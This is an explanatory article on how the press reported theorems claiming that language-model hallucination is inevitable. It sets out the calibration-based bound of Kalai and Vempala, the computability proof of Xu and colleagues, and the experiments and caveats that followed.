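# Press coverage of AI hallucination as mathematically inevitable

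## What hallucination means and what an impossibility proof can show

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Examples include made-up birthdays, dissertations and court cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research that included invented cases.

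Since 2023, several groups of computer scientists have proved that any language model meeting certain conditions must hallucinate. Newspapers, magazines and websites have reported these theorems as proof that nobody can ever eliminate hallucination. Whether the theorems support those reports depends mostly on the conditions, which concern how developers build language models and what counts as an error.

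### From next-word prediction to a chatbot

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens (words or pieces of words), higher for the kind of text people write and lower for gibberish. The probability of a string is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The same model can therefore score a finished sentence or write a new one, drawing each token according to its probability given the tokens before it.

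A model can predict text well and still write false sentences. Kalai and Vempala use the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But if the same model writes sentences like this from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because the rules of language don't determine what a particular person ate.

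Pretraining is the first of two stages in building a language model. Developers run the model over an enormous corpus of text and adjust it until it predicts the next token well, which produces a base model. Nothing in the corpus marks a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, explains the consequence with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to sort the photographs into cats and dogs because cats resemble one another, but no algorithm can learn to label each one with the pet's birthday, because birthdays are close to random. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. Facts that the corpus mentions once or never are like the birthdays, because a model can't predict them from patterns in the rest of the text.

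The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it good answers or reward the answers people prefer, partly to reduce falsehoods. This partly succeeds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, cites several post-training methods that reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in the output. Since post-training can move a model away from the statistics of its corpus, a theorem about base models need not hold for an assistant.

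The product people use is larger than the model and may combine it with a search engine, a calculator, a database and checks on the output. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple check on four leading models. The model answers a question twice, independently, and compares its answers, and the system withholds the answer if they disagree. Errors and correct answers both fell for all four models. Additions to a model can also affect whether an impossibility proof applies. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, write that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as databases and search, because that model gets information about the right answers from outside its training examples. They leave open how well this remedy scales.

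### Three definitions

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination, and at least three definitions are in use in the literature on inevitability.

OpenAI defines hallucination in the everyday sense, as a plausible but false statement, judged against facts about the world. Nonsense strings do not count because nobody would believe them.

Under a second definition, a hallucination is a statement that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend this definition in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, and treat factual accuracy separately. They argue that judging accuracy requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas the training data and the prompt are definite bodies of text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)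 makes the same distinction. The definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this problem by asking models about Wikipedia content, which they assume most developers include, and about things that do not exist.

The third definition, from Xu and colleagues, is much wider. They imagine a reference function *f* that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one input. The term therefore describes the whole model rather than a particular statement, and one mismatch among infinitely many inputs is enough at each stage. The wrong output doesn't have to be plausible, and *f* doesn't have to describe facts about the world, so failing to list every string of a certain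 length counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala, by contrast, observe that people often classify arithmetic mistakes as reasoning errors rather than hallucinations.

Bang and colleagues give examples about the Olympics in which the two definitions lead to different results. In one, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Games after the Paris Games of 2024, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is false, so it is a hallucination in the everyday sense, but it agrees with the training data, so under the second definition it is only out of date. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true of the world but contradicts the prompt, so it is a hallucination under the second definition but not in the everyday sense.

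| Output | Plausible falsehood? | Ungrounded in training data or prompt? | Mismatch with a reference function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cape Town", asked for the latest Summer Games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Tokyo", from a model with data up to September 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, if *f* is up to date |
| "Paris", asked what the Mars document states | No | Yes | Yes if *f* follows the document, no if it follows the world |
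| "I don't know", asked for the latest Summer Games | No | No | Yes, read literally |

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces such disagreements to three choices behind any definition, whether stated or not: a reference world, the part of that world available to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. The disagreement in the Mars example comes entirely from the conflict rule.

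In some of the proofs, the first two definitions no longer differ. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains no errors, so a false statement can have no grounding in it. No such assumption reconciles the third definition with the other two. A proof that every model hallucinates in Xu and colleagues' sense is about mismatches, and applying it to invented court cases takes a further argument.

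### Calibration and abstention

Calibration means that the probabilities a forecaster gives match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

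Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to text. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability *z* make up, on average, a fraction *z* of the language people naturally produce. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because a miscalibrated model predicts its training text less well.

A calibrated predictor can produce false statements when it has to generate text. Suppose the corpus never mentions a certain woman's birthday. The sensible forecast gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is well calibrated. But if the model must produce a date drawn from those probabilities, the resulting sentence is false 364 times out of 365.

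A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, or declining to answer, for instance by outputting "I don't know". Abstention lets a model make fewer errors without getting more answers right. Suppose a model has reliable information on 60 of 100 questions. If it answers all 100 and every guess is wrong, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it abstains on the 40, it still gets 60 right and none wrong. A model that outputs "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates in the everyday sense, but it is worthless. Read literally, Xu and colleagues' definition makes "I don't know" a mismatch whenever *f* returns something else. However, they add in a side note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their result concerns models that eventually answer some question outside their training data.

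Learning to abstain makes a model less calibrated, because a model that declines to answer where its corpus would have supplied a date no longer matches the corpus. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a multiple-choice test. The model's probabilities tracked its results closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and noticeably less closely afterwards. Because the test didn't involve writing freely, it is only indirect evidence about calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

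### Existence claims and rate claims

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing meeting certain stated conditions can have a certain property. The conclusion does not apply to anything that fails one of those conditions.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete two sentences that come up equally often, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model's only input in both cases is "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability, *q*, each time. If it always produces one of the two endings, it errs with probability 1 − *q* on the first sentence and *q* on the second, so its average error rate is one half whatever *q* is. No amount of training data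 can lower that rate. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to current chatbots, which use far more than two words of context.

A proof's conditions are easily lost in conversation. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote both the 2024 proof and OpenAI's paper, said in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* in November 2026, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The second half of his sentence states the condition, which describes base models better than the assistants developers make from them, if GPT-4 is any guide.

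Theorems also differ in their conclusions. An existence claim establishes that at least one error must occur, but not how often errors occur. A rate claim puts a minimum on the share of answers that are wrong, which is one half in the trigram result. Kalai and Vempala explain that they wanted a rate because most language models give every string, including false ones, a probability above zero. It is therefore trivially true that these models can hallucinate, but nobody will notice if the probability is tiny.

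A system can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with probabilities that halve at each step. Suppose all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question *i* with probability (1/2)^*i*. A system that answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one wrongly fails on infinitely many questions, but the probability that the next user asks one of them is (1/2)^21 + (1/2)^22 + …, which adds up to (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Conversely, a system that fails only on question 1 is wrong half the time.

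The probabilities of real questions do not halve so neatly. People ask chatbots about obscure things, which together may make up a large share of the traffic. Suzuki and colleagues also prove a more general result. For any distribution of questions, a suitable training method with enough correct data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even though the set of failures remains infinite. They concede that this may take a huge amount of data, so the theorem does not predict how any product will perform. It does rule out inferring frequent errors from infinitely many errors, which is the inference a reader of *Hallucination is Inevitable* is most likely to make. Xu and colleagues' theorem establishes that hallucinations exist, whereas Kalai and Vempala's concerns their rate and requires the model to be calibrated.

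In September 2025, OpenAI published a list of common misconceptions about hallucination that included "Hallucinations are inevitable". By the end of the month, publications were claiming in headlines that the company had admitted hallucinations were inevitable. One example was Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025).

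## 2023: experts doubt a fix, and a first theorem gives a minimum error rate

On August 1, 2023, the Associated Press published a report by its technology writer Matt O'Brien about chatbots that make things up. Fortune ran it under a headline ending in "This isn't fixable", a quote from Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington. She told O'Brien that the problem is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases".

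Bender argued that word prediction suits spell checkers and translation programs, but that chatbots use it to write whole passages. She said such programs only ever make things up, so when their output is correct, "that is by chance". She granted that developers could tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be obscure and hard for readers to notice.

The industry figures in the report were more hopeful, though few promised a cure. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, said that models predict the next word and that "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-text company Jasper AI, called hallucinations "an added bonus" for customers looking for ideas. He wasn't sure models would ever be perfect but thought they would keep improving. Bill Gates had written in July that he was optimistic models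 could learn to tell fact from fiction over time. Only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a timeline. He had said in New Delhi that June that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these".

Nobody in the report cited a theorem. Bender's case rests on what language models are for, and Altman's on his expectations of progress.

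Other outlets carried the same story with less certain headlines. The local broadcaster KTVZ ran it as *Chatbots sometimes make things up. Is AI's hallucination problem fixable?* and included a sentence missing from Fortune's version, about researchers in Zurich who said they could detect and remove some of ChatGPT's hallucinations. SunStar, a Philippine newspaper, wrote that not everyone thinks the problem is fixable. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* was more certain and added "experts warn" to its headline, although Bender is the only expert in the article who takes that view. In a report on KION, another local broadcaster, her colleague Jevin West said more tentatively that hallucination might be an intrinsic characteristic of chatbots, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the question of a solution "a matter of intense debate".

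### What became of the forecasts

Altman's two-year forecast period ended in June 2025. That month, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) concluded that hallucination-free AI "may be a forever problem". NDTV reported that Altman said on OpenAI's new podcast that AI "should be the tech that you don't trust that much". People were still talking about hallucinations, so he was wrong that they would have stopped by then. His prediction that the problem would be in a much better place is too vague to judge without choosing a measurement.

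Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction, then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had similar trouble. Their market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* quoted Bender, and its estimated chance of a fix was at one point 8%. One test proposed in the comments was whether anyone could still find a prompt that produced a hallucination, and another was whether the rate had fallen by 95%. A model could fail the first test and pass the second, so the traders were partly betting on the meaning of "fixed".

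### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

In November 2023 Kalai and Vempala posted a theorem about how often a model must hallucinate, and they presented it the next year at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule or a pattern, such as what a particular woman ate last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

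Suppose every document in a model's training corpus states one arbitrary fact, all these facts are true, and the documents are independent random draws from everything people write. Some facts that people write about will not be in the corpus. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source states one of them. If the missing mass is 20%, about one new document in five will state a fact that is not in the corpus.

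Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, because it concerns text outside the corpus, but the corpus can provide a good estimate of it. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus divided by the number of documents. This is called the singleton rate, or the monofact rate in Kalai and Vempala's terminology. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it is now named after him and Alan Turing.

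If you remove one document at random from a corpus of 1,000, its fact is missing from the other 999 exactly when it appears only once in the full corpus. So the chance that a document contains a fact not found in 999 others equals, on average, the singleton rate. One more document hardly changes that chance, so the singleton rate also estimates how likely document 1,001 is to contain a new fact.

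A bigger corpus does not necessarily have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### From unseen facts to false statements

In a corpus of 1,000 documents where 200 facts appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 200/1,000, or 20%, so the facts in the corpus account for about 80% of what people write. A model that only repeated those facts would be miscalibrated by 20 percentage points, because they would make up 100% of its output instead of 80%. About a fifth of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that don't appear in the corpus.

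Most of those statements will be false. Because the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the corpus distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. Suppose there are a million false candidates for every true one, which is plausible for lunches because any combination of person, dish, restaurant and date is a candidate. However the model divides its 20% among the candidates, on average only about a millionth of that share goes to true ones. The model's hallucination rate is therefore at least about 20%.

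The full inequality subtracts three things from the singleton rate:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3*F*/(δ*H*) − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

Here *F* is the number of true candidates, *H* the number of false ones and *n* the number of documents. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of facts and corpus.

The last term is large in small examples. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and with 1,000 documents the term comes to 19.6 percentage points. That leaves a guaranteed floor of less than half of one percent, so the 20% in the example is a good estimate rather than a guarantee. With a million documents and 200,000 singletons, the term shrinks to 0.6 points and the guaranteed floor is just over 19%. Real corpora are far larger than that, so the sampling term is negligible for them, and the bound depends on whether the assumptions hold.

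Kalai and Vempala also show that a much higher minimum would not hold for every calibrated model. They prove this by constructing an artificial model that memorizes its corpus. In the example, it would state a random known fact 80% of the time and a random unseen candidate 20% of the time. It would be a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

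### What the theorem needs

The theorem's minimum error rate depends heavily on calibration, falling by one percentage point for each point of miscalibration. Good prediction alone does not guarantee a minimum. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%, so it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its standard prediction score worsens by at most the base-2 logarithm of 100, about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. The model is useless, and it is so badly miscalibrated that the theorem sets no minimum for its error rate.

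The facts must also be free of patterns. In the strict version, every unseen candidate is equally likely to be true, and equally likely on average to come up in what people write. Kalai and Vempala also allow some candidates to be more likely than others, up to a fixed factor, but the bound is then weaker. The assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model that learns the habit can correctly state lunches it has never read about.

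False candidates must greatly outnumber true ones. For yes-or-no questions a blind guess is right half the time, and the inequality then guarantees nothing.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. A request to name "the 15 Elves of San Salami" encourages the model to invent names, while a prompt that already contains the relevant facts can make invention unnecessary. The theorem also does not treat abstention separately. Text that states no fact does not count as an error, and a model that learns to abstain loses some calibration, which lowers the minimum error rate. OpenAI's September 2025 paper extends the analysis to prompts and abstention.

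The other simplifications, such as error-free training data and a world that never changes, mostly make the result more striking, because they rule out the usual explanations for hallucination. Kalai and Vempala concede that models trained on real text might hallucinate less than in their idealized setting, for instance because one document can contain several facts.

### What it leaves unexplained

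The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in a model's training data, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. It therefore doesn't account for some of the most notorious errors of 2023, when chatbots invented references to books and articles. Authors, publishers and indexes all advertise real publications, so most of these should appear many times in the data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many references. They also see no clear statistical argument that a model must invent things when it summarizes a document it has been given, since a system could check the summary against the source and discard the mistakes.

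The introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* says the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated. Shortening the title to *Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes it much easier to repeat than this caveat, but leaves out the condition that the model is calibrated.

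Of the people O'Brien quoted, Amodei came closest to the theorem with her phrase "some rate". Bender's "by chance" fits it less well. Statistics don't force a calibrated model to err on a fact that its corpus repeats a thousand times, and when the model gets such a fact right, the repetition, rather than chance, explains why.

Calibration can even be a reason for optimism. In April 2024 Raza Habib, a former Google researcher, told Fortune (2024) that a solution would come "within a year". He argued that models already learn calibration in training and that developers only had to work out how to preserve it while making the models easier to steer. His date was wrong, but his reasoning is compatible with the theorem, because a calibrated model's probabilities help a system identify which statements to withhold. Kalai and Vempala make a related point, citing studies in which researchers detected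 hallucinations from a model's internal state, its probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

Outsiders can't easily test the theorem on a commercial chatbot because they can't count the singletons in its corpus. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built small models on data they controlled. Kalai and Vempala later reviewed the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published it in February 2026.

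For the simplest experiment, Miao and Kearns took film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by varying how often records were repeated. They trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on each resulting set of 10,000 records and had it generate 10,000 new records. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full collection of true ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

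The results move in the direction the theorem predicts, but they are not a close check on the minimum error rate. A perfectly calibrated model trained only on singletons should hallucinate almost all the time, and these models did so half the time. The inequality can still hold because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide to what to vary and did not strictly test it, since the exact relationship shifted between models and datasets.

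They then changed the model's calibration while holding the singleton rate constant. They gave extra weight to a small random subset of the training records, which made the model overconfident about those records and less likely to produce statements it was unsure of. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

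Miao and Kearns repeated the exercise with four older neural language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, which they trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. For the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

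The same late intervention made hallucination worse in both GPT-2 models. Repetition reduced their hallucination only when it came at the start of training, and then by 8–10%. Since GPT-2 is much closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, the 40% in the paper's abstract is a poor guide to what developers could expect. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start bringing up the repeated facts unprompted. Their experiments do support the theorem's main practical implication, that the minimum error rate shifts when developers change the data or give up some calibration.

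### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't completely avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration, at least within Kalai and Vempala's setting.

They begin with a weakness in the original result. The strict version assumes both that unseen candidates are equally likely to be true and that they are equally likely to come up. If one keeps only the first assumption, the error term grows with the corpus. For a perfectly calibrated model the floor becomes

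missing mass − *K*(*n* + 1)/(δ*U*)

where *K* is the largest possible number of true statements and *U* is the number of statements absent from the corpus. Once *n* exceeds about *U*/*K*, the subtracted term is greater than 1 and the bound is empty. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, this happens by the time the corpus reaches a million documents. At 99% confidence it happens at about 10,000. A reader might conclude that enough data could eliminate hallucination.

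Das and Srivastava close that gap with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability a model gives to statements outside its corpus. A model innovates if this rate is above zero. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the corpus contains only truths. Almost all innovations are also hallucinations. All *U* unseen statements are equally likely to be true and at most *K* of them are, so any unseen statement the model might produce has at most a *K*/*U* chance of being true, or one in a million in the example. A model that innovates at all therefore almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

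That is an existence claim, but similar reasoning gives a rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times (1 − *K*/(δ*U*)). In the example, at 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of what the model produces from outside its corpus is false. Neither corpus size nor calibration appears in the formula. Calibration matters only because a calibrated model must innovate whenever the missing mass is above zero. An uncalibrated model avoids hallucination only if it produces nothing from outside its corpus.

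The result is less impressive when Das and Srivastava restate it in terms of missing mass, which a developer can estimate before training. The minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model is roughly the missing mass divided by *K* + 1, where *K* is the number of true statements. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the bound guarantees only about one hallucination in five million outputs. It holds under weaker assumptions than Kalai and Vempala's, but a bound that small shows little more than that some hallucination must occur.

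Two assumptions remain, that truths are rare among the candidates and that the corpus gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. Das and Srivastava show that the second can be loosened by a fixed factor, as in the original paper, but not that it can be dropped. It is also the hardest assumption to believe of a capable model. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the corpus might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a sentence that Wikipedia lacks, even if that sentence is a correct new sum or a sound inference.

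Their experiments don't settle how much this matters. When Das and Srivastava repeated Miao and Kearns' set-up with small word-prediction models, every innovation was a hallucination, but they admit this was to be expected from data with so little structure. They also trained such models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each new output could be a review. The share of outputs the judges rejected closely tracked the innovation rate, but they were assessing whether the text read like a review, not whether it was true.

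Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They suggest that feedback could reduce hallucination even while a model continues to innovate. The proof depends on the model having no information about unseen statements beyond what its corpus contains, and a developer who checks the model's outputs and retrains it on the results supplies such information.

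## 2024: the proof that every computable model fails on some question

In January 2024, two months after Kalai and Vempala posted their theorem, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli released *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The conclusions sound similar, but Kalai and Vempala reason statistically about facts missing from a corpus, while Xu and colleagues use computability theory, which studies what programs can do with unlimited time and memory. Their proof doesn't involve calibration or rare facts, and it covers every language model that a computer could run.

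### The three theorems

Xu and colleagues set their theorems in what they call a formal world. It contains a numbered list of every finite string of text and the reference function from their definition of hallucination, *f*, which they call the ground truth. Both *f* and the language model are computable, meaning a program can work out the output for any string in a finite number of steps. During training the model receives correct input-output pairs in order, so it passes through a series of states: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two, and so on.

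Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates only if it gets something wrong in every one of these states. A model that makes a million errors during training and then reaches a state with none therefore does not count as hallucinating.

Theorem 1 covers any list of models, finite or infinite, that a program can generate. For every such list, there is a computable *f* with respect to which all the models hallucinate. Theorem 2 adds that, for some *f*, every model on the list, in every state, is wrong on infinitely many strings. No program can generate a complete list of the models that always produce an answer, so Theorem 3 covers models individually. For any computable model, there is a computable *f* with respect to which it hallucinates on infinitely many strings.

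### How to build a truth that every model gets wrong

The proofs use a diagonal argument, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the early 1890s. Suppose there are only three models and three yes-or-no questions, and the models give the answers in the table. Reversing each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold, gives the last row.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
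|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | **Yes** | Yes |
| Model C | No | No | **No** |
| Ground truth | No | No | Yes |

Model A is now wrong on question 1, Model B on question 2 and Model C on question 3. Each gets the other two questions right. The same method works for an endless list of models. A program can find the correct answer to question 50 by running model 50 on it and choosing a different answer, so *f* is computable.

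More training doesn't help, because each state of each model gets its own place on the list. Xu and colleagues interleave the states: Model A untrained, Model B untrained, Model A after one example, Model C untrained, Model B after one example, and so on. The models train on answers from *f* while *f* depends on the models, but this isn't circular, because the state in any given place has seen only the answers to earlier questions, which the recipe has already fixed.

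For Theorem 2, the correct answer to question 3 must differ from the answers of all three models. Yes-or-no questions have too few possible answers for that, but there are infinitely many strings to choose from. If the models answer "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", the correct answer can be "Lille" or even an arbitrary string such as "xqz". Model A is then wrong on every question, Model B from the second question onward, and Model C from the third.

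Xu and colleagues also give a version about rankings. Suppose a model learns a ranking of films from examples, and the ranking grows by two films at a time. At each step, the model is asked whether one of the new films ranks below the other. The two are then ranked so that its answer is wrong, and both are placed above all the earlier films. The finished ranking is consistent and a program can compute it, yet the model gets the next question wrong however many examples it has seen. Xu and colleagues describe such orderings as an abstraction of real ones, including chronologies, although the dates of real events don't depend on a model's answers.

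### What the theorems leave open

The proof starts with a model and then constructs a function, treated as the correct answers, that the model fails to match. Facts about the world don't depend on the model in this way, since Canberra was the capital of Australia before anyone built a language model. The theorems establish that for every model there is some function it fails on, but they give no way to tell whether that function has anything to do with facts such as national capitals.

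Every computable *f* also has a perfect model, the program that computes *f*. That program is missing from the list in Theorem 1 because the diagonal construction guarantees that *f* differs from everything on the list. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove that for any list of computable functions that a program can generate, one model can learn every function on it from a finite number of examples, without hallucinating. The theorems rule out a single model that can learn every computable function.

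Suzuki and colleagues later proved a stronger version, in which every computable model, judged against the same ground truth, answers infinitely many questions incorrectly. No program can compute this ground truth, since such a program would be a model that never errs.

All of these are existence claims, so a model could meet the definition of hallucination even if it failed only on gibberish a billion characters long that nobody will type.

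Abstaining isn't a safe answer under the theorems either. Xu and colleagues exempt only a model that never answers, and say the diagonal argument applies as soon as a model answers one question outside its training data. A model might decline every such question except one, to which it correctly replies that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The diagonal argument then produces a formal world in which the right answer is something else, but the model is still right about the real Australia.

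### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. They reason that the formal world is part of the real world and that real language models are computable, so what holds for all computable models in the formal world must hold for real models too.

Real models are computable, so that premise is sound. But "the formal world" is many worlds, one for each function *f*, and the theorem shows that each model fails in a world constructed to defeat it. To conclude that the model fails in the real world, one has to show that people there want the answers this particular *f* gives.

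Suppose a program runs a chatbot on a question, takes the answer and changes its last letter. Someone then asks the chatbot what the program will print for that very question. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, it can't be right, because the program will print an altered version of whatever it answers. The question has a definite answer, so the theorem identifies a limit on actual machines. But the reply "I can't predict that" would also count as a mismatch, even though it isn't false.

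Xu and colleagues make a better case with problems that are hard for any computer, where the correct answers aren't constructed to defeat the model. One example is listing all strings of *n* letters made from "a" and "b". There are 2^*n* of them, so any model whose running time grows only polynomially with *n* must fail once *n* is large enough. Xu and colleagues say all existing models are in that class. For another example, deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total, the result depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no fast method solves every case.

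These limits are real, but they also apply to people and ordinary software. For *n* = 300, the list of strings would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so a sensible system would decline to write it out.

Most everyday hallucinations involve problems that are easy to compute, such as finding a birthday or a court case in a database. Xu and colleagues list among their limitations that their theory doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities. They add that it offers little insight into probabilities, and elsewhere they are optimistic that developers can reduce the severity of hallucination in many applications. The theorem therefore explains little about the errors that made hallucination a public concern.

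### Experiments with strings and rankings

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Both companies have long since replaced these models.

One task was to list every string of a given length made from "a" and "b". Each model had three attempts and succeeded if at least one list was complete. Llama 2 managed strings of up to two letters, Llama 3 up to three, GPT-3.5 up to five, and both versions of GPT-4 up to six. All five failed at seven letters, which required listing 128 strings.

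This is weak evidence for the theorem because the models failed well inside the limit it sets. That limit applies to lists that grow beyond any polynomial bound, whereas a list of 128 seven-letter strings has 896 letters, far fewer than the models could output. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the models failed at such short lengths. Their instructions also told the models not to reply with a script, although a few lines of code would solve the task.

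For a ranking task, the researchers disguised binary numbers by writing "a" for 1, "b" for 0 and a dollar sign for "less than". They gave the models examples covering the numbers up to 8 or 16 and asked whether further statements were true. All five models failed every version. In versions where the statements involved numbers missing from the examples, the researchers also gave credit to a model that answered "unknown" every time. They were therefore more lenient about abstention in their scoring than in their definition of hallucination. The models didn't benefit because their answers tended to be inconsistent, for example "unknown" to one statement and "true" to its reverse.

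The last test asked models to return a particular character of a string, a task that a model can provably learn. Every model could find the first character, but none could reliably find the fifth once the string was 256 characters long. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few examples of counting, that the models fell short of their theoretical abilities, or both. Developers could try to fix either problem.

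### A change to the abstract

The 2024 abstract states that language models cannot learn all computable functions and "will therefore always hallucinate". The February 2025 version states that they "will therefore inevitably hallucinate if used as general problem solvers".

The new wording is closer to the theorem. "Always" could be read to mean that a model hallucinates in every answer, or at least in every use, and the proof supports neither. The added condition limits the claim to models that must handle any computable function, which a system that only answers questions about a company's holiday policy doesn't have to do. But Xu and colleagues changed only part of the abstract. They left the title unchanged, and in the next sentence they still call hallucinations inevitable for real-world models, without the condition.

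The older wording also stayed in use. Hidde de Vries, a Dutch web-accessibility specialist, quoted it on his blog after the words "Researchers show that hallucination is inevitable".

A summary can include the condition and still be inaccurate. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) correctly limits the result to general problem solvers, but then illustrates it with a model that guesses at a rare fact missing from its training data. That example fits Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The diagonal argument doesn't depend on whether a fact is rare, and a reader who merges the two proofs may think the result about missing facts is as general as the result about computable functions.

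### An appeal to Gödel

In September 2024, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, researchers at the company United We Care, made a more sweeping claim in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They argue that every stage of a language model's work has some chance of producing a hallucination, and that no improvement in design, data or fact-checking can remove that chance. Springer published the paper in a conference volume in 2025.

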